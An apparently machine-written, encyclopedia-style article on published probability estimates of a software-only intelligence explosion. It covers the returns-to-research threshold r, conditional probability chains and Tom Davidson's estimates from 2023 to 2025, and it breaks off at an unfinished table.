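# Published probability estimates of a software-only intelligence explosion

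## The software feedback loop and the threshold that decides it

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems that do AI research improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote about machines in general, while the later version concerns whether better programs alone could cause the explosion, without new factories or chips. Since 2023 research groups, individual researchers and survey respondents have estimated how likely this is. Most of the analysis behind their estimates compares how fast the AI research workforce grows as software improves with how fast further improvements get harder to find.

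Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI capabilities to AI research, feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or fully autonomous development. They and their co-authors stopped using it as a technical term and wrote "self-sustaining acceleration" instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines the idea formally as a growth rate of AI technology that keeps rising as the technology improves, with the numbers of human researchers and chips held fixed. This definition excludes bursts that die away and steady exponential growth, however fast.

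### Hardware, software and the speed of each loop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs to AI progress: computation, algorithms and data. Writers on intelligence explosions mostly use a coarser split into hardware and software. Hardware means more or better chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), software covers everything else: a model's structure, its training methods and data, and the prompts and helper programs ("scaffolding") that let a finished model use tools or work through a long task. Data doesn't fit neatly under software. In mathematics and coding, AI systems can generate data by attempting problems and checking the results, which takes only chips. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress in a field like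 biology might have to wait for slower and costlier feedback from the real world.

Researchers use effective compute to put both kinds of gains on one scale. It is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer finds a training method that reaches the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that algorithms have recently become about six times as efficient each year, so developers need about a sixth of the previous year's training computation to reach the same capability.

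Forecasters usually count such gains in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or three orders of magnitude, has recently been enough for a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At Epoch AI's rate, software alone would supply that increase in a little under four years.

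The split is less clean than this arithmetic suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both increase efficiency more in larger training runs. If the stock of chips had stayed fixed over those years, some of what now counts as software progress might not have appeared.

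A software feedback loop can run faster than a hardware one because nothing has to be manufactured. Davidson and colleagues compare the delays in three loops. When AI systems improve software, the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months at the frontier, and refinements made after the main training run take much less time. When AI systems improve chip technology, chipmakers must install the new technology in factories and then produce enough chips to matter, which takes many months. When robots build more chip factories, each round takes years. Software work is also entirely digital, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows, so Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to take over that loop first. If the software loop proves too weak, the chip loops could still drive an intelligence explosion, though probably a less sudden one, so a low probability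 of a software intelligence explosion does not imply a low probability of any intelligence explosion.

### One turn of the loop

AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do all the research and engineering work of an AI developer. Forethought, a research organisation, calls such systems ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") and describes them as able to do the job of any remote research worker at a leading company. Until AI research is fully automated, the tasks that only people can do may slow the rest of the work. Afterwards, the size of the workforce depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run.

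AI could supply a great many researcher-equivalents from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, while frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's chips could generate in a day by 500,000, the approximate number they count as a day of research. That second figure is based on how many tokens models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks.

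The weak point is the assumption that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Forethought considers a case in which the first of these systems need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million running copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, at least until efficiency improved.

In the feedback loop, AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips find an improvement, such as a way to run each copy with half the computation. The same chips can then run twice as many copies, and this larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner than the smaller one would have. Some improvements make each copy a better researcher instead of reducing the computation it needs. Forethought counts such an improvement as one doubling of software if it adds as much cognitive output as doubling efficiency would.

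Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model that measures progress in research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, which doubles the number of researchers. The first doubling therefore takes two months. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the number of papers needed instead rises by only half each time, two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half. Each later doubling comes faster still, and the doublings converge on a date eight months after the start. The threshold is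 the point at which each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

### The growth equation and r

Economists have a standard equation for this kind of race, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995 on how research drives technology. Write A for the level of software and E for research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × E^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find: the further software has come, the smaller the percentage gain from a given effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research effort adds up. With λ at 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work, an effect that economists call stepping on toes.

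While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good supplies twice the research labor. Replace E with A and the two exponents merge:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

with a different constant. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If it is smaller, growth slows down. The ratio of the two is the returns to software research:

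r = λ / β

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. At exactly 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate. When λ is 1, for example, A^β grows linearly with cumulative research effort, so doubling that effort eventually doubles A^β, which is 1/β doublings of A. Forethought's two toy cases have r values of about 0.6 and 1.7. Because the definition does not depend on who does the research, analysts can try to measure r today from the work of human researchers.

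If λ = 1 and r = 1.2, β is about 0.83 and the merged exponent is about 0.17. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.17, or 1.12, so the next doubling takes 0.89 times as long. The infinite series 1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + … sums to about nine, so infinitely many doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first. If λ = 1 and r = 0.8, β is 1.25, the merged exponent is −0.25, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. The table gives all times in units of the first doubling.

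| r (with λ = 1) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 6.3 | about 9.2 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | no finite total |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 | 24.6 | no finite total |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain, and a fairly small difference in r can change the time they take from six times the length of the first doubling to almost 25 times. λ affects this timing even though it doesn't affect the threshold. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 18 times as long as the first doubling instead of nine.

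A loop below the threshold can still be fast for a while. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and software first doubles in one month, a pace that the sudden arrival of millions of AI researchers might produce. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, which Forethought considers very roughly comparable to a current year of AI progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined. The threshold determines whether progress accelerates after automation, not how large the initial jump is.

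The result depends heavily on the step from A to E. If better software means copies that need less computation, proportionality is straightforward. If it means more capable copies, the model needs an assumption about how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth, and Chan and colleagues call theirs "potentially questionable". Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects to using a single scale because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than a leading scientist. Tadepalli's alternative separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computation on those tasks. Each has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion. More copies do not help with a task that no copy can do, and if AI learns to do more tasks on the same chips, each task gets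 less computation. In this model, an explosion requires AI to approach full automation fast enough, but not to reach it.

Papers define r differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for 1 + λ − β. The threshold is still 1, but the worked case of 1.2 above would be about 1.17 under Ord's definition.

### What stops the acceleration

Taken literally, an r that stays above 1 produces infinitely good software at a finite date. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes this will happen. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a precedent from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same type of curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

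Part of the reason is that every round of improvement takes time. Ord proves that if the time per round cannot fall below some minimum, growth cannot reach infinity at any finite date, no matter how much each round adds. Forethought argues that training runs can get shorter as algorithms improve, so the need to retrain would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time per round can shrink towards zero. In his sketch of what would happen if it levelled off, the growth rate climbs from a human pace to a machine pace, stays there for a while, and then falls as the technology approaches a ceiling.

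How far software can improve is very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that there is room for about 12 orders of magnitude of improvement. Roughly five would bring the first human-level systems up to the learning efficiency of the human brain, and another seven might be possible beyond that. At the limit, r is zero because no amount of research could improve software further. So r must fall below 1 before software reaches the limit, and the practical effect depends on how much software improves before r does.

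The worked example suggests that limits on the speed of progress could take effect before software runs out of room to improve. If r stays at 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month, then after thirty doublings, a gain of nine orders of magnitude, the next would take about a day. That is roughly the fastest pace that Davidson and colleagues consider plausible even in theory. Delays could limit progress much earlier. If every round needed a new three-month training run, even keeping up the opening pace of one doubling a month would require each round to bring three doublings.

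### The range of published estimates

Published probabilities of a software intelligence explosion range from low figures to well above one half. They come from research organisations such as Forethought, GovAI and Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project (which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*), safety researchers and AI company staff giving personal views, and respondents to surveys and forecasting panels. Davidson and colleagues in March 2025 and Tadepalli in October 2026 used different methods and both estimated close to even odds. The probabilities are not all for the same event, and some are conditional on full automation of AI research while others include the chance that it does not arrive in time.

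## What a published probability is conditional on

For a software intelligence explosion to happen by a given date, AI systems have to take over AI research completely, r has to be above 1 when they do, and the loop has to keep accelerating for long enough to matter. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an unconditional probability, which leaves every earlier step uncertain:

P(explosion by a date) = P(full automation by that date) × P(r above 1, given full automation) × P(the loop lasts long enough, given both)

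Authors often publish only part of this product. Take an invented forecaster who puts the three factors at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. That one set of beliefs supports at least three headlines:

| What the invented forecaster reports | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| r is above 1 when AI research is fully automated | 0.6 | 60% |
| The loop accelerates and lasts long enough, given full automation | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% |
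| All of this happens, including full automation by the date | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 18% |

Forecasters who give the same figure can also disagree about the factors behind it. A second invented forecaster with factors of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 arrives at 18% too. If full automation came tomorrow, the first forecaster would move to 30% and the second to 20%, though neither would have learned anything about how fast software ideas run out. When unconditional estimates rise because AI agents are getting better at research, the whole rise may come from the first factor.

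### One discussion, several events

People who know the subject well can easily misread one another, as they did in early 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum, under a comment by the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen. The comment addressed a related question, whether the leading developers could build AI capable of taking over without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. Greenblatt and Mallen thought this was about 75% likely to be feasible, if AI that outperforms top human experts arrives before 2040, and about 60% likely to happen in practice.

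A reader asked whether the word "feasibility" explained the gap between the two numbers, and it probably does. Anything that happens must have been feasible, so the two numbers imply an 80% chance that developers pursue a software-only intelligence explosion if one is feasible. The reason given in the comment is that expanding chip production is slow and difficult, so a developer who can manage without it probably will.

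Neither number is a probability of a software intelligence explosion. Greenblatt and Mallen list other ways to reach the same outcome, such as ordinary progress that happens to be fast at the right moment, large purchases of existing chips, or a one-time boost from automation that then fades. They also think an explosion might not be enough, since it could be too slow without extra chips.

When a reader asked about the large weight placed on an explosion in particular, Greenblatt answered with a rough calculation from past trends and a separate estimate of about 50%. A footnote defined the event as an explosion that raises effective compute more than 500-fold above trend, or roughly five years of algorithmic progress.

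Tom Davidson, who works on the same question for Forethought, replied with a list of corrections and concluded that Greenblatt's probability should be higher. This puzzled other participants. One had thought Davidson's own probability was about half of Greenblatt's. Another quoted an older document in which Davidson first gave 85% and then, in an appendix, 65%, but recalled hearing a more recent figure of about 25%. Davidson then explained that the comments in this thread concerned only whether r would be above 1 when AI first fully automates AI research, regardless of the size of the gain that followed. Davidson thought an explosion might not last long even if r started above 1.

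The difference in definitions could by itself produce a twofold gap between the estimates. A 500-fold gain is 2.7 orders of magnitude, and Davidson's median guess elsewhere was that an accelerating loop, if it began, would run for two to three. On that guess, roughly half of the explosions that meet Davidson's definition would end before meeting Greenblatt's.

In the thread, Davidson made the simplifying assumption that r falls by the same amount with every order of magnitude of improvement and reaches zero at physical limits about ten orders of magnitude away. On that assumption, if r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about 1.7 orders of magnitude, a gain of less than fiftyfold. To stay above 1 through a 500-fold gain, r would have to start at about 1.37. Greenblatt expected r to hold up better at first and fall faster near the end, which would lower the starting r needed for the longer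 explosion. After the exchange, Greenblatt's estimate moved to about 60%.

### Questions to ask of each figure

Six questions are enough to place most published estimates:

- What does the figure assume has already happened?
- Does it have a date, and does the date belong to the event or to the condition?
- How large must the acceleration be, and how quickly must it come?
- Does the stock of chips stay fixed?
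- Does the figure exclude a deliberate slowdown?
- Is it the output of a model or the author's overall belief?

"Full automation" can mean more than one thing. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an August 2025 paper that Davidson co-wrote, measures time from the point when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. Together, these systems would do 900 times the thinking of the original staff. Someone might expect AI to be able to do every research task by a certain year but doubt that any company could afford a workforce of this size that year.

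Before that point, weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easier software improvements, leaving fewer for the systems that complete the automation. The paper therefore lowers its estimates of r and of the remaining room for improvement. It also includes a version without those two adjustments, in which the boost from automation arrives gradually over five years. The explosion is faster in that version, and Davidson's explanation is that removing the adjustments had a larger effect than phasing in the boost.

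Dates can also cause confusion. The year 2040 in Greenblatt and Mallen's comment is part of the condition, and they give no probability there that expert-beating AI will arrive by then. Other forecasters give dates for automation but no probability for the explosion. The AI Futures Project uses a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027, the first factor in the chain, somewhat below 50%. He expects that a SAR could build better AI and would therefore lead quickly to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, but he gives no probability for that second step.

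In the same post, from November 2026, Mowshowitz warns that "different people are talking about different things" when they discuss timelines. He distinguishes between the arrival of a particular capability, visible effects in the physical world, the end of human involvement in AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A software intelligence explosion could come before or after several of these.

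### Years of progress, chips and slowdowns

Estimates of an explosion's size often use "years of progress", but they don't all define the unit the same way. The August 2025 paper puts about 60% on an explosion that compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% on one that compresses more than ten. Both figures assume that the automated workforce has already been deployed. The paper counts total progress from better software and more computation, and assumes that each has recently contributed half. Greenblatt's five years count only algorithmic progress.

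The two thresholds are close when converted to effective compute. Davidson equates ten years of total progress with about ten orders of magnitude, so three years is roughly a thousandfold gain, while Greenblatt's five years is 500-fold. The three-year threshold is therefore the higher one, even though it is fewer years. The definitions still differ in that Greenblatt counts only the gain above trend, and the paper sets a one-year limit that Greenblatt's definition lacks.

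The paper also holds computation constant, although AI companies will almost certainly keep buying chips. When a commenter asked how much this matters, Davidson gave a rough estimate that realistic growth in computation might make the explosion two to three times as fast, so that ten years of progress would take six months instead of twelve. The total after a full year might still be only about eleven years of progress, because progress slows fairly quickly once r is below 1. Holding computation constant therefore affects estimates of speed more than estimates of the eventual gain.

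Greenblatt's definition, by contrast, allows a developer to buy large amounts of hardware during the explosion, provided that software alone could have sustained it. This condition depends on what would have happened with fewer chips, which would be hard to verify afterwards. An observer who saw AI progress speed up while data centers were growing would have to estimate how much of the acceleration came from software.

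A deliberate slowdown affects only some factors in the chain. A government can delay full automation or stop a loop that has begun, but it cannot change r by passing a law. Mowshowitz writes that if nobody acts to slow developers down, it would be surprising, though not shocking, for them to have nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He considers coordinated action by companies or governments a real possibility that would lengthen the timeline, so the overall probability of a SAR by then would have to account for it.

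### A model's output and its author's belief

The model behind the August 2025 paper is simple enough to fit in four lines of code. Its authors chose a plausible range for each input, ran the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, and counted how often progress passed each threshold. The resulting probabilities reflect only the uncertainty included in those ranges.

One reader objected that the paper's detail went far beyond its evidence. One of its guesses is that fundamental improvements could make learning algorithms 3 to 30 times as efficient as the brain's, and the reader asked what ruled out 300 or three million. Davidson defended the simulation as a way to make the reasoning transparent, but accepted that the real uncertainty about the limits was much wider than in the simulation. Davidson wrote that it would be fair to use a wider range and put more probability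 on very dramatic explosions. The 20% probability of ten years of progress in one year therefore doesn't fully represent Davidson's view of that event.

After another commenter found an arithmetic slip in the paper's estimate of how far learning efficiency could rise above that of the human brain, Davidson raised the upper end of the range from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude and reran the model. The chance of more than three years of progress in under a year hardly changed. The chance of more than ten years rose by about ten percentage points from around 15%, and the chance of more than fifteen years within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. The estimates for the extreme explosions therefore seem more sensitive to this input than the estimate for the moderate one.

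A personal credence can also reflect doubts about the model itself, including whether the growth equation is wrong, but readers cannot trace which doubts affected it or by how much.

### Correlated steps

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if each one takes the earlier steps as given. People who estimate the three factors separately can easily forget this, and it matters because full automation and r are likely to have common causes. If software improvements are plentiful, AI systems will probably learn to do research sooner, and r is also more likely to be above 1 when they do. Fast automation is therefore evidence for a high r.

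Suppose the invented forecaster's original factors of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 are averages over two equally likely worlds. The factors are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 in the world where software improvements are plentiful, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the world where they are scarce. Multiplying the averages gives 18%, as before. Multiplying the factors within each world gives 50.4% and 3.6%, which average to 27%, so the error is 9 percentage points.

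The chain formula also gives 27% when each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. Full automation by the date is twice as likely in the first world, so if it happens, the odds of that world rise to two to one and the second factor becomes 0.7. An r above 1 is further evidence for the first world, so the third factor rises to about 0.64.

Correlation does not always raise the total. If companies reached full automation mainly by buying enormous numbers of chips, its arrival would be weak evidence about software. If they got there by using up most of the available algorithmic improvements, the loop would begin with fewer left to find. Full automation that came only in the 2040s, after many years of heavy research, would suggest that improvements were hard to find, so a condition such as "before 2040" may select for worlds where r is higher.

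The second and third factors are also linked. Under Davidson's straight-line assumption, an r that starts at 3 stays above 1 for more than six orders of magnitude, while an r that starts at 1.1 falls below 1 in less than one order of magnitude. Forecasters who put 60% on r above 1 could therefore differ widely on how long the loop would last, depending on how far above 1 they expected r to be.

### Long chains

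Multiplying many probabilities tends to give a low result even when no single step looks unlikely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is of interest here for its use of this method, multiplying ten probabilities to reach 0.4%. The estimate is for the deployment by 2043 of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, defined as under $25 an hour. That requires cheap, capable robots and a massive expansion of chip and power production, neither of which a software intelligence explosion needs. Superhuman AI that was too expensive for general use would not meet the definition.

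The first two steps are inventing the necessary algorithms (60%) and a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%). The next three are the cost target (16%), robots (60%), and the expansion of chips and power (46%). The last five are avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), by delay that AI causes or advises (90%), by war (70%), by pandemics (90%) and by economic depression (95%). Apart from the cost target, none of these probabilities is extreme, but ten steps at 80% each would multiply to only 11%, and these ten have a geometric mean of about 58%.

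Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They wrote that such a result could mislead if it ignored parallel routes to the same outcome or used unconditional probabilities where conditional ones belong. They believed they had avoided both mistakes. They argued that their steps were generic enough to cover many kinds of AI technology, and that their conditional estimates differed from their unconditional ones, some higher and some lower. For instance, a world on its way to transformative AI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war.

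This is a reasonable defense, but it makes the probabilities hard to estimate. To judge the war step, a forecaster has to imagine a world where the seven earlier steps have already succeeded, then decide what counts as derailment. In an online discussion of AGI forecasts, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to a 70% figure for war. He asked whether it referred to a war that made AGI impossible, and explained, "I don't understand what 70% is a probability of". The larger disagreement was about how much success at one step would help with later ones. Christiano thought that automating research would radically shorten the time to AGI, so one success could make several later steps much easier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did consider acceleration by AI, but they expected little of it in chip hardware, where known physical constraints already limit energy efficiency.

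The three-step chain for a software intelligence explosion is much less exposed to this problem, but anyone can lengthen it. Suppose a critic of the invented forecaster adds seven more requirements, including short enough training runs, enough computation for experiments and no war that interrupts the work, and gives each a generous 90% probability. The total falls from 18% to under 9%. Most of that fall would be double counting, because the forecaster's 0.5 for a loop that lasts long enough should already include those risks.

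Short chains can also underestimate the probability by leaving out a route to an explosion. The formula at the start of this section requires full automation first, but in Tadepalli's model an explosion can begin while people still do some of the research. If that is possible, the product of the three factors is too low by the probability that an explosion begins by the date but full automation does not happen by then.

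## Tom Davidson's estimates from 2023 to 2025

Tom Davidson has published estimates about a software intelligence explosion since 2023, first at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and later at Forethought. He has also published most of the calculations, so readers can see which assumptions matter most. The earliest estimates come from a long report on "takeoff speeds", which he announced in draft on 23 January 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

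### Three probabilities in the 2023 report

Most of the report concerns the period before developers have what Davidson called AGI, meaning AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. The software loop matters mostly after that. Davidson asked how long AI would take to get from automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to automating all of them. His model covered spending, chips and algorithms, and the help that partly capable AI would give to all three. Its median estimate was about three years.

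In an appendix, Davidson estimated the chance that software progress would then accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. He first counted only efficiency gains, which let developers run the same AI with less computation, and put the chance that progress would accelerate through these alone at about 50%. He raised the figure to about 85% after adding capability gains, which make each copy a better researcher. He then lowered it to account for further doubts, writing, "Overall, I'm roughly ~65% on a software-only singularity occurring". His median guess was that the acceleration would last for two to three orders of magnitude.

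Davidson's estimate of an even chance from efficiency gains alone fits the data he had. When he fitted the growth equation to past research spending, each doubling of cumulative spending had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, which is only just above the threshold. He called one input to this fit shaky and deliberately chose a slow rate of past progress for another. The rise to 85% depends on how much extra research a more capable AI copy can do, which is harder to measure than efficiency.

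In the report's summary, Davidson called the acceleration "more likely than not" and listed several things that could prevent it. Software improvements might have become much harder to find by then. Progress might have to wait for expensive experiments or for training runs that last months. And if AGI turned out to need very little computation to train, developers might reach it before they had enough chips to run a large AI workforce.

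All three percentages are conditional on AGI being developed. Davidson's simulations gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks. If that date and the strength of the feedback loop were independent, his 65% would imply roughly a one-in-three chance that full automation arrives by 2043 and sets off an intelligence explosion.

Davidson also expected AI to go from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks, in less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down. An undated set of slides on the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, gives a more cautious estimate, that this is "more likely than not" to take under 12 months. Neither is a forecast of a software intelligence explosion, because Davidson expected the supply of computation to be growing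 very fast at that point and the first doubling of software after AGI to take a month or less. A few quick doublings and many new chips might therefore be enough to reach superintelligence even if the software loop was already slowing down.

### The talk at Anthropic

In September 2023 Davidson gave a talk at the AI company Anthropic, later published as *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*. This time he used AGI to mean AI that could do all the cognitive work of researchers at an AI company, which is close to the later definition of full automation. He gave no probability but described the evidence on r. In Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, each doubling of efficiency had taken slightly less than twice as much effort as the one before. Davidson called this "pretty borderline" and said it pointed to being "very slightly in the Foom world" ("foom" is slang for runaway self-improvement).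 He warned that the data were very noisy and that results from image recognition might not carry over to AGI.

Davidson emphasised the danger of software progress becoming ten times as fast as in 2023, which he considered a real possibility. Ten times the rate Epoch AI had measured would improve training efficiency by about four orders of magnitude in a year, comparable to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4. This acceleration would not require an r above 1.

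Davidson thought the strongest objection was that AI researchers would have to wait for large experiments, though he did not find it decisive. He was less worried about the time needed to retrain models. If AI researchers had found improvements worth a factor of 10,000, a developer could train the next model for one month instead of three, losing a factor of three but still keeping a more than 3,000-fold improvement.

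He also told the audience that nobody really knew what would happen if research labor suddenly became abundant and other inputs did not. He knew of no well-measured case of this in any scientific field. Many economists he had talked to expected bottlenecks. In the most extreme version of their view, no amount of extra labor would make progress more than two or three times as fast.

### Eth and Davidson, March 2025

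Davidson estimated r again in a March 2025 paper for Forethought, written with Daniel Eth. They started from the image recognition estimate of 1.4 and raised it for two reasons. Gains from better training algorithms multiply with gains from other improvements, such as fine-tuning and methods that let models think faster, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Capability gains might plausibly double it again. Their best guess for r under recent conditions was therefore between about 1 and 4.

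Those conditions included a rapidly growing supply of chips. With chips fixed, researchers could run fewer experiments and would lose the chance to find algorithms that only work at new, larger scales. Eth and Davidson lowered their range for r to about 0.5 to 2. They thought r would be near the bottom if progress needed large experiments, and near the top if much of it could come from work that uses less compute, on prompts and scaffolding.

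They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed constant after full automation and nothing social or political prevented it, "though we can't be confident either way". The main text gives no percentage, but their range for r is symmetrical around 1 on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster who spread probability evenly over it on that scale would put exactly 50% on r above 1. That is close to the nearly even odds in Davidson's other paper of that month, written with Hadshar and MacAskill.

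Eth and Davidson also thought that an explosion was more likely if full automation came soon, before r had fallen far.

### Six estimates of r

In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden published *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which has a more detailed estimate of r. They added computation for experiments to the growth equation. In their version, research effort is

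labor^α × computation^(1 − α)

with α (alpha) at 0.5, so the compute share is also 0.5. If computation is constant, only the first part can grow, and the returns to software research become

r = λα / β

Their median values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which correspond to an r of 0.3 / 0.25, or 1.2. They estimated r from data in six stages and derived β from it.

The last column of the table is an added calculation. It shows the probability of being above the threshold at each stage, assuming the uncertainty always ranges from a third of the median to three times the median, as in Davidson and Houlden's final estimate.

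| Stage | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 65% |
| Add capability gains | 2.8 | 97% |
| Add post-training improvements | 4 | 100% |
| Subtract for less growth in experiment computation | 3 | 100% |
| Subtract for a fixed scale of hardware | 1.7 | 74% |
| Subtract for steeper returns by 2030 | 1.2 | 58% |

The first estimate again comes from Epoch AI's work on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden considered these data the best available.

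Davidson and Houlden then doubled r to account for capability gains. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. Small machine learning experiments suggested that the better model was as useful as doubling the number of copies of the old one about 1.7 times, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5 times. Davidson and Houlden trusted the experiments more and settled on 2.

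The next increase, by a factor of 1.45, covers improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding. These could be a large source of progress if they let AI systems think faster. The increase is modest because such methods may have strongly diminishing returns when the underlying model stays the same.

The first deduction accounts for experiments. Researchers used to be able to run more experiments of a given size every year because computation was growing, but they could not do so with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter for this, for two reasons. They argued that the most important experiments use about as much computation as training a leading model, and that researchers had not been able to run more of those because leading models kept getting bigger. Experiments also matter less for post-training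 improvements.

The deduction for fixed hardware scale is larger. Each time hardware reached a new scale, researchers could easily discover algorithms that only work at that scale. OpenAI's measurement of progress in image recognition partly avoids this effect because it tracked the computation needed to reach one fixed level of performance. OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, against Epoch AI's nine months, so Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 9/16. This deduction may still be too small for language models, because most of the extrapolated gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* came from two changes that help more in larger training runs.

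Finally, they expected returns to get worse before full automation. They used the same straight-line decline as in Davidson's exchange with Greenblatt, with the limits ten orders of magnitude away, so an r of 1.7 falls by 0.17 with each order of magnitude of progress. They allowed for three orders of magnitude by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5.

### What the range implies

Davidson and Houlden gave r a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, in which equal ratios are equally likely. For example, r is as likely to be between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 0.8 and 1.6. The probability that it is above 1 is the part of the range above 1, measured in logarithms:

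ln(3.6 / 1) / ln(3.6 / 0.4) = 1.281 / 2.197 = 0.58

They rounded this to about 60%, fairly close to the 2023 estimate of 65%. It is the probability that progress accelerates at first, given full automation and a fixed stock of chips, not how long the acceleration lasts. If the limits are 11 orders of magnitude away, which is the paper's central estimate, r would have to start at about 1.33 to stay above 1 through Greenblatt's 500-fold gain. Under the same distribution, the probability that r starts at least that high is about 45%.

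The 58% estimate depends heavily on choices that the evidence barely constrains. If Davidson and Houlden had used only the machine learning experiments for capability gains, with a factor of 1.7 instead of 2, the final median would have been about 1.02 and the probability 51%. Using only the human productivity studies would have given a median of 1.5 and a probability of 68%.

The last deduction also seems inconsistent with another part of the paper. It assumes that today's software is ten orders of magnitude from the limits. Elsewhere, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is that the first fully automated researchers will be 11 orders of magnitude from the limits, and they add three to get the distance from the present, which makes 14. Using 14 instead of ten, r would fall only to about 1.34 by the time of full automation, and the probability of acceleration would be 63%.

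Capability gains matter more than either of these. Without capability gains, the same adjustments give an r of about 0.6, and the probability falls to 27%. Davidson and Houlden considered efficiency gains separately in an appendix, where they estimated r at between 1 and 2 and concluded that it was still fairly likely to be above 1. But they adjusted only for the difference between training a model and running it, and for post-training improvements. They left out the three deductions for fixed chips and steeper returns, which together multiply r by about 0.3 and would put the efficiency-only estimate between 0.3 and 0.6. The paper's reasoning therefore implies that an explosion probably requires AI researchers to become more capable, not just more efficient to run.

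### The other inputs

Whether three or ten years of progress fit into one year also depends on how fast the loop runs at the start, how much further software can improve, and how much parallel research helps.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
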